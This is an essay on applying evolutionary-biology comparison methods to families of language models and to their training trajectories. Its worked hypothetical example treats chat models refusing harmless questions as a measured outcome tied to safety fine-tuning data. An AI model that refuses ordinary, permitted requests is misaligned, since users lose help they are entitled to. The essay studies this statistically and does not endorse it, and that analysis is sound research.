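The link between prefixes and prepositions holds both within and between language families. When a language becomes more prefixing, it tends to become more likely to have prepositions. The link between number of speakers and number of sounds exists only between families. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in the Americas and in Australia and Oceania, so geography and history probably explain the link, rather than any effect of population on sounds.

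The same could happen with models. If a training choice correlates with a behaviour across families but not within them, the cause may be another difference between the families, such as the text used to train their base models.

### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's solution uses the differences between sibling species. Siblings inherit the same traits from their parent, so any difference between them must have arisen after they separated. These differences are independent of one another, even though the species are not, if the tree is right and the traits change at random. Felsenstein assumed that each trait follows Brownian motion, a random walk in which the trait is as likely to go up as down and the variance of its total change is proportional to the length of the branch.

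Each model has a value for the training choice, $x$, and one for the behaviour, $y$. The calculation has six steps.

1. Take two models, $i$ and $j$, that are each other's closest relatives, and subtract the values of one from those of the other.
2. Divide both differences by $\sqrt{v_i + v_j}$, where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the lengths of the branches leading to the two models. Siblings that separated long ago have had more time to drift apart, and this step puts all the differences on one scale. The results are called contrasts.
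3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, which is the average of the two models weighted by $1/v_i$ and $1/v_j$.
4. Lengthen the branch above the ancestor by $v_i v_j/(v_i+v_j)$, because its values are only estimates.
5. Repeat until the whole tree has become a single point. With $n$ models, this gives $n-1$ contrasts.
6. Correlate the contrasts in $x$ with those in $y$:

$$r = \frac{\sum X_k Y_k}{\sqrt{\sum X_k^2 \, \sum Y_k^2}}$$

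Unlike an ordinary correlation, this one doesn't subtract the averages. The choice between A − B and B − A is arbitrary, so the average of the contrasts has no meaning.

No published study appears to have applied independent contrasts to language models, so this example is hypothetical. A developer makes two chat models from one base model and releases neither. It then fine-tunes the first into A and B, and the second into C and D. All six branches of this family tree have length 1. Let $x$ be the percentage of safety examples in each model's fine-tuning data, and $y$ the percentage of harmless questions the model refuses.

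| Model | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 30 |
| D | 9 | 29 |

The ordinary correlation between $x$ and $y$ is 0.98, with a p-value of 0.018. It looks as if safety examples make models refuse too much.

The contrasts A − B and C − D are both −1 in $x$ and +1 in $y$. The estimated ancestor of A and B has $x = 1.5$ and $y = 9.5$, and the estimated ancestor of C and D has $x = 8.5$ and $y = 29.5$. The length of each ancestor's branch increases from 1 to 1.5.

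| Contrast | Difference in $x$ | Difference in $y$ | Sum of branch lengths | $X$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −1 | 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| C − D | −1 | 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ancestor of C and D − ancestor of A and B | 7 | 20 | 3 | 4.04 | 11.55 |

The products $X_k Y_k$ add up to 45.67, and the squares add up to 17.33 and 134.33, so

$$r = \frac{45.67}{\sqrt{17.33 \times 134.33}} \approx 0.95$$

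The p-value is 0.054. Both tests have two degrees of freedom, so the two-sided p-value is $1-|r|$. The correction weakens the evidence slightly, and a researcher might conclude that the correlation still mostly holds.

### One old split

The correlation remains positive only because of the split between the two unreleased chat models. That split contributes 46.67 to the sum of products, while each pair of siblings subtracts 0.5 because the model with more safety examples refuses slightly less often.

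The two chat models might have differed in many ways besides their safety examples. Perhaps the developer wrote new refusal guidelines before making the second, or used a different method of reinforcement learning. Either change could have caused the extra refusals, which C and D would then have inherited. Contrasts avoid counting the split twice, once in C and again in D, but they can't show which difference caused the refusals.

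Josef Uyeda, Rosana Zenil-Ferguson and Matthew Pennell argued in *Rethinking Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* (2018) that a single large evolutionary change deep in a tree can make a phylogenetic test significant. In the constructed case, if the gap between the two ancestors were four times as wide, at 28 points in $x$ and 80 in $y$, the p-value would fall from 0.054 to 0.0035, although there would still be only one event.

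Looking at the contrasts can reveal the problem. If a trait changed by a steady random walk, its contrasts should be roughly the same size. Here, the largest contrast in $y$ is 16 times the size of the others, so something unusual probably happened on one of the old branches.

The obvious remedy is more events. A researcher could take several unrelated base models and fine-tune each of them twice, once with many safety examples and once with few. Each pair of siblings is then a separate test. If safety examples made no difference, all six of six pairs would differ in the same direction with probability $2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.03$, so six base models could be enough to detect a consistent effect. Biologists have to search for natural pairs of this kind, but researchers with enough computing power can make them and keep everything else the same within each pair.

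### Where contrasts strain

Contrasts assume random change, but developers tend to push models in the same directions. This does little harm if siblings have had equal amounts of training, because their shared gains cancel when one is subtracted from the other. It does more harm when the amounts differ. Suppose each round of fine-tuning adds 2 points to both traits, for unrelated reasons. A model with three rounds will then score 4 points higher on both traits than a sibling with one. Every unequal pair pushes the correlation upwards, although neither trait affects the other. Living species have all had the same time to evolve since their common ancestor, so biologists who study only living species largely avoid this problem.

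The method also requires branch lengths, and it isn't clear how to measure them for a model. The length could be the number of training steps, the distance the parameters moved or the change in the model's answers, and these measures can give very different lengths. In the constructed case, the result depends heavily on the lengths of the two older branches.

| Length of each older branch (recent branches = 1) | Correlation of contrasts | p-value |
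|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

If the shared branches have length 0, the four models have no shared history after the base model, and the contrasts reproduce the ordinary correlation exactly. If they have length 10, random drift would produce a gap between the two families about as large as the one observed, so the evidence for a correlation disappears.

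Biologists can partly use the data to decide how much to correct for shared ancestry. Pagel's λ, which *Generating the Unheard* (2026) uses in reconstructing ancestral sounds, multiplies the part of the expected resemblance that comes from shared ancestry. At λ = 1 relatives resemble each other as much as the random walk predicts, and at λ = 0 they are no more alike than unrelated species. In the tree above, A and B share half of their path from the root, so the random walk predicts a correlation of 0.5 between them. With λ = 0.4, the predicted correlation would be 0.2.

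Not every trait follows the family tree closely. *Brain scaling and diversity in musteloids* (2026) tested this in the group that includes weasels, otters and raccoons, and found that close relatives had similar brains on nearly every measure except the balance between the front and rear parts of the brain. For that balance, one standard test found a weak resemblance among relatives (p = 0.035), but the estimate of λ, 0.64, was not significantly different from 0 (p = 0.109). A model's tone might depend mostly on its last round of fine-tuning, while its knowledge of geography comes from its base model. If so, it would be a mistake to correct both by the same amount. However, estimating λ takes far more than four models.

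The tree may also be wrong. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021), a study of how much different sounds help distinguish words in Australian languages, repeated its tests on 1,000 likely family trees to show whether a result depends on a doubtful branch. The same approach would work for models with uncertain parents. It would not help with merged or distilled models, because none of the trees would show all their parents.

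### Simpler safeguards

Without a reliable tree, the easiest way for a researcher to avoid the worst double counting is to keep only one model per family. The comparison of 21 base models that included five sizes of BLOOM and five of OPT would shrink to 13 at most. The researcher should choose the models before seeing the results, or repeat the analysis with a different random choice from each family. The constructed case has only two families, so this leaves two models. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so no test is possible.

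Keeping only one model wastes information about differences within families. A regression with family effects uses it, by giving each family $j$ its own baseline $\alpha_j$:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ then depends only on comparisons between members of the same family. In the constructed case it is −1, so the apparent effect of safety examples has reversed. But this approach treats all members of a family as equally related, as if Spanish were no closer to Portuguese than to Greek, which is one reason linguists moved on to trees. It also can't measure the effect of a choice that never varies within a family.

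Researchers often use clustered standard errors instead, which widen the margins of error to allow for resemblance within groups. *GYROval* reports that this method works poorly with fewer than about 50 groups. Few comparisons of language models include that many unrelated families. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5 per cent false alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent.

A good way to check whether a pattern is general is to fit it to all the families but one and test whether it predicts the one left out. Yax and colleagues did this when they used distances from PhyloLM to predict models' scores on standard tests, because scores can be highly correlated within a family. In the constructed case, the pattern fails this check. A line through A and B predicts that C will refuse 3 per cent of harmless questions and D 2 per cent, but they refuse 30 and 29 per cent.

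### Why models make the same mistakes

All these safeguards require knowing which models to group together. The obvious approach is to group models that share a developer or a parent model, but models that share neither can also be surprisingly similar.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used published answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. On Helm, where every question has four options, the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if both had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 per cent and the chance level 13 per cent.

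In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues had 20 models score how well résumés fitted jobs. They imagined firms that each used one of the models and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. With the models, about 20 per cent got none, roughly what five or six independent firms would produce. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since some applicants suit none of the jobs.

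Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes into account how confident the models are. For each question, they calculated the probability that two models would give the same answer, and averaged it to get the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$. They then worked out the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach, and took

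$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on average, and each question has four options. Unrelated models would both give the right answer with probability 0.36 and the same wrong answer with probability $0.4 \times 0.4/3 \approx 0.05$, for a total of 0.41. If the two models agree with probability 0.6, then $\kappa = (0.6 - 0.41)/(1 - 0.41) \approx 0.32$. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend.

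#### Descent

Descent explains some of the agreement. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the Hugging Face models, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance, so most of the excess agreement remains even between models with no recorded connection.

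The precision of these figures is doubtful because the regression double-counts models. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, and the regression treats each pair as a separate observation even though every model appears in 348 of them. The reported margin of error of 0.1 points for shared architecture is therefore probably much too small. Kim and colleagues did limit each individual uploader to five fine-tuned models, so that no one person's models would dominate.

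Some related models come from different developers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared the parameters of Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, with those of Meta's Llama 2-70B and found overwhelming evidence that the two were not independent. Goel and colleagues' rule would treat this pair as unrelated.

Kim and colleagues found that, on Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. By comparison, a Llama model that reads images and the text-only model Meta says it was based on agreed on 97 per cent of their shared errors. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation for the match between Google's and Writer's models, but the answers alone can't establish how the two are connected.

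#### Shared data

Models that never exchanged parameters may still have learned the same mistakes from the same text. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that language models are therefore not independent of one another.

Agreement between different companies' models is weaker confirmation of a finding if the models learned from the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of bias in how models treat the world's writing systems, collected 12,000 answers from models by Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. The patterns of bias were very similar, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 across the six pairs of models. The study concludes that the bias does not come from one model's training pipeline, which seems right. But it describes the four models as independent, and their developers may have used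 much of the same web text. That overlap would not change whether the bias is widespread, but it would weaken the evidence that each training pipeline produced the bias independently.

#### Convergence

Unrelated models could also agree because the questions lead them to the same wrong answers. A good multiple-choice question includes a plausible wrong answer that a model would be drawn to only if it had learned something about the subject. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that better models may choose the closer ones.

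Mistakes in the answer key could also have a large effect. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the key is wrong on 30 of them. Two unrelated models make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong options. If each knows the true answer to 60 per cent of the questions, both are marked wrong on about 178, and they agree on 36 per cent of those. If each knows 90 per cent, both are marked wrong on only about 38, most of them faulty questions, and they agree on 73 per cent. Agreement doubles because the models know more. This can't be the whole explanation for Goel and colleagues' trend if faulty questions look like hard ones, because they found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. They leave the cause open.

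#### Telling them apart

Similar parameters are much better evidence of descent than similar answers, because networks trained from different seeds can learn the same behaviour but are unlikely to store it in the same places. *Independence Tests for Language Models* applied its tests to 21 models from six unrelated families, all with the Llama-7B architecture. Tests based on the parameters reliably separated related from unrelated pairs, but a test based on how far the models' predictions diverged did not.

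When two models' parameters are secret, the most informative similarities between them are quirks that serve no purpose. Two students who both write that Paris is the capital of France may never have met, but if both misspell the same name in the same unusual way, one of them has probably copied. Biologists similarly give more weight to shared traits that natural selection is unlikely to have produced twice. If two models give the same wrong answer, that is strong evidence of common descent when the answer is rare and arbitrary, but weak evidence when the mistake is a tempting one. Even strong evidence of this kind doesn't show whether the models share parameters or were trained on the same text.

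An experiment could separate these causes. If a mistake comes from the parent's parameters, a model trained on the same data from new random parameters should not make it. If it comes from the data, that model should make it, but one trained on different data should not. If models that share neither parameters nor data still make the mistake, it arose by convergence. The last test is the hardest, because collections of web text large enough to train a good model tend to overlap.

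### The claim of convergence between brains and AI

The largest claim of convergence concerns models and people. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 AI models with brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. Image models processed the same photographs, and language models processed their captions. For each model, the researchers measured whether pictures that produced similar brain activity also produced similar activity inside the network. They called the result brain alignment.

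Models that did better on standard tests tended to have higher brain alignment, with a correlation of 0.89 across 36 language models ($p < 10^{-12}$) and 0.53 across 594 vision models. Shen and colleagues interpret this as convergent evolution, comparing it to the camera-like eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately.

A biologist who claims convergence has to count independent origins, which Shen and colleagues did not do. Their 36 language models come from families such as Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi, and some are fine-tuned versions of others. Tulu 3, for example, is the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They report correcting for testing many benchmarks, but report no correction for relatedness. Yet when they grouped models by their patterns of brain alignment, the language models often clustered by family.

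If the 36 models counted as only six independent ones, and the correlation across those six were still 0.89, the p-value would be about 0.02, which is moderate evidence but far weaker than a p-value of one in a trillion. Model size, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, might also explain part of the correlation, since larger models tend to score higher on tests and could have higher brain alignment for unrelated reasons.

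Two comparisons within model families support the overall correlation between brain alignment and test scores. Tulu 3 had higher brain alignment and higher test scores than Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned with a method called SimPO had lower brain alignment and lower scores than the standard version. But Shen and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, and two pairs would both agree with the correlation by chance a quarter of the time. Making the same comparison for every parent and child model in the set would be a much better test.

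Shen and colleagues also followed individual models through training. In the Pythia models, correlations between brain alignment and test scores across checkpoints ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, all with p-values below 0.01. Checkpoints from one run are even less independent than sibling models, because each develops from the one before. Almost any two quantities that rise during training will correlate across checkpoints.

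Even if families are counted correctly, the word "convergent" is still a problem. Octopus eyes evolved independently of ours, but language models learn from text that people wrote, so any brain-like organisation they have may come partly from traces of human thought in that text. In this respect they are more like distilled models. Vision models are a somewhat cleaner test, although people also chose and labelled the photographs that many of them learned from. The correlation was much weaker among vision models.

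## Checking whether a large model's training repeats smaller models

Developers often train a series of models of different sizes on the same data, and during training the largest may pass through states that resemble the finished smaller models. If it does, researchers could learn about the middle of an expensive training run by studying a cheap finished model. Biologists studied a similar claim about embryos for decades before abandoning it.

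### Haeckel and von Baer

In 1866 the German biologist Ernst Haeckel proposed that ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny, meaning that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors, from the oldest to the most recent. Oxford University Press' *Further Development 24.1.2*, a textbook supplement, lists the three rules he relied on. Under correspondence, each embryonic stage matches an ancestor's adult form, so the fertilised human egg represents a single-celled organism and the human embryo with slits in its neck represents an adult fish. Under terminal addition, a new species arises when a stage is added to the end of development. Under truncation, the older stages get shorter, since otherwise a human pregnancy would have to include the whole history of life.

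Karl Ernst von Baer had already published a rival account in 1828. He observed that embryos of related species begin with a shared general form and later develop the features special to each species, without ever passing through the adult forms of other animals. All vertebrate embryos, for example, have slits in the neck, which become gills in fish and parts of the jaw or ear in other vertebrates. Von Baer also made fun of ranking animals by how far they develop. He imagined birds writing the embryology textbooks and noting that humans, who have no true feathers, never get as far as a nestling.

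The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould told the history of Haeckel's law in his 1977 book *Ontogeny and Phylogeny* and, according to Barnes in *Ontogeny and Phylogeny (1977), by Stephen Jay Gould*, gave several reasons for its fall in the early twentieth century. One came from the British zoologist Walter Garstang, who pointed to the axolotl, a Mexican salamander that keeps the feathery gills of a larva all its life and breeds in that state. Its adults look like the young of its ancestors, but Haeckel's law requires the young to look like ancestral adults. Genetics and experimental embryology then gave biologists direct causes for what happens in an embryo, so they no longer needed ancestry to explain it. Haeckel's drawings were also an embarrassment, since he modified and simplified several of the embryos he used to illustrate his idea, as *A Standard System to Study Vertebrate Embryos* notes.

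The axolotl is an example of heterochrony, a change in developmental timing. Its reproductive organs mature while the rest of its body stays larval. According to *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, a review of plant development, Haeckel coined the word for exceptions to his own law. By the middle of the twentieth century, biologists were using it for any difference in timing between related species, whether or not one repeats the other. The embryologist Gavin de Beer also rejected terminal addition. *Modularity, homology, heterochrony* quotes his conclusion that evolutionary novelties can appear at any stage of development.

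Von Baer's rule has needed changes too. It is usually drawn as a funnel, wide at the start because many species share the same early form. Later biologists argued that related species can differ considerably as early embryos and are most alike in the middle of development, which gives an hourglass instead. *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis* traces this idea to observations by von Baer and Haeckel. *A Standard System to Study Vertebrate Embryos* denies that embryos have any highly conserved stage.

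### Turning the two rules into tests

Both rules can be restated for a large and a small model trained from scratch.

| | Haeckel's version | Von Baer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about animals | An embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors | Embryos of related species start alike and then diverge |
| Claim about models | Midway through training, a large model behaves like an earlier, smaller finished model | Models of different sizes behave alike early in training and differ more later |
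| Result that would count against it | No checkpoint of the large model resembles the finished small model closely | Differences between sizes don't grow as training goes on |

The small and large models can be alike early in training under both versions, so telling the versions apart requires comparing the fully trained small model with the large model's checkpoints. Under Haeckel's version, the small model should resemble a large model whose training stopped early, while under von Baer's it should have behaviors that the large model never has.

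The first task is to choose which checkpoints to compare. It is better to match them by loss on the same held-out text than by step number, because developers may use different batch sizes for different models. Researchers often report this loss as perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ for a loss of $L$. A loss of 2.08 corresponds to a perplexity of 8, roughly as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

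Matching the loss isn't enough, because the loss is an average. Suppose a text has four tokens. One model assigns the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. Both have a loss of 1.50, but each does well where the other does badly. The second step is to compare the predictions item by item, for example by correlating the log-probabilities that the two models give to the same tokens.

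That correlation needs a baseline. *PolyPythias* found that runs of the same Pythia model with different seeds disagree on many individual questions, so we should not expect a large model to match a small one perfectly. A fair version of Haeckel's claim is that some checkpoint of the large model matches the finished small model as closely as a second small model trained with a new seed does.

The third step is to compare the order in which abilities appear. Embryologists do this with event pairing, which records for every pair of events whether the first happens before, after or at the same time as the second. Suppose a large model acquires five abilities in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a small one in the order A, B, D, C, E. Five abilities make ten pairs, and the models agree on the order of nine. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would agree with the large model's on at least nine pairs,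 so a random order would agree this closely about 4 per cent of the time. Two abilities that first appear at the same checkpoint count as a tie.

### Matching models by loss

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared six of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six trained on the same 300 billion tokens, with different batch sizes. The researchers took about 100,000 tokens from books and tracked how well each model predicted each token during training. They fitted a line to each token's perplexity and sorted tokens into those the model was still learning, those whose predictions had stopped changing and those it was forgetting. About 60 per cent of tokens fell into one of these groups.

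Tokens that had settled in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training had also settled in larger models, but tokens that had settled in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones. The large models had therefore learned roughly everything the small ones had, and more, as terminal addition would suggest. The settled tokens were mostly function words and punctuation.

When Xia and colleagues plotted these groups against perplexity on held-out text, the curves for models of different sizes largely overlapped. Average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks also depended on perplexity far more than on size. They concluded that models of different sizes learn the same phenomena in the same order. However, the curves show averages over groups of tokens, so they are weaker evidence than agreement on each token would be.

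They also found two exceptions. The first is that larger models got worse for a while and then improved on the tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model was forgetting, whereas that model kept getting worse, even when compared at the same perplexity. This may be partly a selection effect, since tokens chosen because one model did badly on them will tend to look worst in that model.

For the second exception, Xia and colleagues generated text that is likely under a small model but not under a large one. At each token they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million one and chose from what remained. The result was grammatical but strange, and among fully trained models, the larger ones gave it lower probability. During training, the 1.3-billion model at first got better at predicting such text and then got worse, while the smallest model showed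 no such reversal. This fits Haeckel's version quite well, since the larger model seems to pass through a stage that the smaller one never leaves. But checkpoints of different sizes with the same overall perplexity gave this text different probabilities, so they were similar but not identical.

Haeckel's claim therefore holds up better for OPT models than it ever did for animals, at least on broad averages. The OPT models share their data and most of their training recipe, though, and Xia and colleagues warn that the link between perplexity and ability could be less clear across models trained on different text. A model from 2026 and a finished model from 2020 differ in much more than size. The study also can't test von Baer's claim about the earliest stages, because its first checkpoint of the largest model comes at step 4,000, after about 8 billion tokens.

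### Phases of word prediction

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) shows earlier stages. The researchers studied more than 1,400 checkpoints, including those of Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also trained 18 small models, six each of the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures, and saved 73 checkpoints of each. Transformers, the design behind Pythia and most other language models, rely on attention heads, whereas Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next.

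The researchers wanted to know how much of a model's behaviour simple rules could reproduce. One is a word's frequency, which they call its unigram probability. Another is its n-gram probability, which depends on the few words before it. If "at the end of" occurs 1,000 times in the training data and "the" follows it 600 times, the 5-gram probability of "the" in that position is 0.6. The last is how similar the word's meaning is to the average meaning of its context. They fitted the formula

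$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx b_0 + b_1 \log p_1(w) + b_5 \log p_5(w) + b_s\, s(w)$$

where $p_1$ is the word's frequency, $p_5$ its 5-gram probability and $s$ its similarity to the context. A large $b_1$ means that the model favours common words, and a large $b_5$ means that it favours words that usually follow the previous four. The test sentences did not occur in any of the models' training data.

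Every model went through the same three phases. In phase one, $b_1$ rose sharply from about zero, so the model was mostly learning which words are common. In phase two, $b_1$ fell and $b_5$ rose. In phase three, both began to level off. In a separate analysis, the correlation with n-gram probabilities peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on for longer sequences.

At the end of phase one, when a model knows little beyond word frequency, the three rules together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. The fit then fell, most of all in the largest models, but stayed above 50 per cent. The later behaviour that the rules leave unexplained includes much of what makes large models useful.

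The phases always came in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models with 117 and 345 million parameters, the smaller one was ahead. Models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia did, even though each of their steps covered only a quarter as many tokens. A biologist would call these differences heterochrony, in the sense that requires only a comparison between relatives, not a known ancestor.

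The models' resemblance over time looks more like an hourglass than a funnel. Repeat runs of the small Pythia models differed slightly in the first ten steps, when their random starting parameters still mattered. Among the 18 new models, predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards, even between architectures. Models of different sizes then diverged, as the larger ones moved further from simple word frequency. The close agreement among the 18 models is weak evidence about the end of training, because they have similar sizes and stopped after 4,000 steps.

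The size differences also suggest a way to test Haeckel's version. Michaelov and colleagues report that fully trained small models match long n-grams about as well as large ones do, but stay closer to word frequency. The test could plot $b_1$ against $b_5$ for every checkpoint of every Pythia size. It would support Haeckel if all sizes follow one path and the small models stop sooner, and von Baer if the paths diverge so that no large model ever has a small model's final pair of values. The code and data are public, so the plot requires no new training.

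### Where the order is less tidy

Narrower abilities are less regular than word prediction. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, tested ten models with 3 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 67 sets of sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical and an ungrammatical version, and a model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The researchers classified the shape of each set's learning curve over one pass through the training data.

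In the smallest Pythia model, up to 48 per cent of the curves were S-shaped, with a long flat start and then a sudden rise, and none had the common shape, in which fast early gains level off. In larger Pythia models, more than half had the common shape and none was S-shaped. Small and large models may still learn in the same way. If a larger model learns the same thing earlier, its flat start may be over before the first checkpoint tested, and an S-shaped curve would then look like one with fast early gains. Heterochrony, a change in the timing of development, could therefore produce this pattern when combined with gaps in the record. The researchers also classified the shapes partly by eye, which may have affected the figures.

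Other curves are harder to explain by timing. Bunzeck and Zarrieß call more than a fifth of the Pythia curves ill-behaved, meaning that performance fell or kept jumping about. Within one grammatical topic, such as agreement between subject and verb, some sets improved while others declined in near mirror image, so the average over the topic looked smooth. Like Haeckel's simplified drawings, such an average can mislead by removing differences that a reader needs to see.

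Bunzeck and Zarrieß also describe a 2022 study by Choshen and colleagues, which found that two architectures learned grammatical phenomena in a stable order whatever their starting parameters. Some of that study's learning curves declined too, so the models did not only gain abilities during training. Models that learn in the same order could still forget in the same way.

Inside the models, large and small Pythias also develop at different speeds. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, compared each layer's activity at every checkpoint with its activity at the end of training. They used a score called centred kernel alignment:

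$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert}$$

The matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold the activity of the two versions of the layer on the same tokens, one row per token, after subtracting the averages. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two versions arrange the tokens in the same pattern, apart from rotation and scale, and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

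After a fifth of training, the average scores in the 2.8-billion-parameter model were about 0.8 for one type of component and 0.7 for attention. Both were about 0.5 in the 70-million and 160-million models, which kept changing for most of their runs. According to Diehl Martinez and colleagues, small models also tend to get worse late in training, a problem other researchers call saturation. A small model that does so may reach a state that no large model passes through, which would be evidence against Haeckel's version.

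The study doesn't test this, because it compares each model only with its own final state. The same score works for layers of different widths, so researchers could compare a finished small model with every checkpoint of a large one. If Haeckel's version is right, the score should peak partway through the large model's training and then decline.

### A common list of skills

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a reason why models of all sizes might learn in one order. They suggested that a language model's abilities consist of many separate skills, which models learn roughly in order of how often each is useful. If the $k$-th most useful skill matters on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the avoidable loss of a model that has the first $n$ skills is roughly proportional to

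$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the number of skills would halve the avoidable loss. The hypothesis explains why loss falls smoothly as models grow, even if each skill appears suddenly.

It is also the purest form of Haeckel's version. Every model learns the first part of the same list of skills, and a larger model only gets further down the list. A fully trained small model with the first 1,000 skills should then match the large model at the point in training when it had 1,000. The OPT tokens that settled in small models and then in large ones fit this prediction. The declining grammar curves and the tokens that models forget don't fit it, unless some later skills interfere with earlier ones. Michaelov and colleagues found a mild case of replacement, in which reliance on word frequency fell as reliance on 5-grams rose.

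### Why a shared order needs no shared ancestor

Darwin, relying on von Baer's rule, used the resemblance between embryos as evidence that species share ancestors. The same reasoning fails for models. The Pythia models of different sizes each started from their own random numbers, so none inherited parameters from another, and a Mamba model couldn't simply take over a transformer's parameters. Yet these models went through the same phases. Two models of unknown origin that learn in the same order may therefore be unrelated.

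Training on the same data with the same learning method is enough to explain why small and large models learn patterns in a similar order. In Pythia's training, a pattern that occurs once in 100 tokens appears about 21,000 times in every batch and pushes the parameters in much the same direction at every step. A pattern that occurs once in a billion tokens appears about once in 480 steps, or 300 times in the whole run. Any network that learns by gradient descent will tend to learn the common pattern first. Its size affects how many rare patterns it can learn afterwards.

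Michaelov and colleagues go further and suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive factor. They have good evidence that architecture matters less, but weaker evidence that the same is true of data. OpenWebText and the Pile, the collection that Pythia learned from, both contain a lot of English web text. When the researchers swapped the two collections' word counts in their formula, the results barely changed, so the collections are too alike to show what different data would do. All the models also learned by gradient descent, so the study can't separate the effect of the task from that of the learning method.

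A developer could test this explanation by training two models on the same text, except that one copy contains a rare construction 100 times as often. If the construction kept its place in the order of learning, frequency would not be setting that order. Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment, which moved documents to an earlier stretch of training, supports the role of data for individual facts, but not yet for broad abilities.

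The tests themselves could also create a shared order. One set of sentence pairs in Bunzeck and Zarrieß's study always contrasts a word like "her" in the correct sentence with "herself" in the wrong one. In a large collection of web text, "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself", so a model that has learned only word frequency would tend to pass. Most models pass this test almost from the start, perhaps for reasons unrelated to grammar. If researchers rewrote such tests to remove the shortcut and the shared order disappeared, the order would have come from the tests.

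Descent would become a serious explanation if related models learned abilities in a shared order that unrelated models did not follow. Engineers can make a large model by enlarging a trained small one, which is terminal addition in a literal sense. Comparing such a model with one of the same size trained from random parameters on the same data would show how much inheritance adds. If both learned in the same order the abilities that the small model lacked, inheritance would have given the enlarged model a head start without changing the order of learning.
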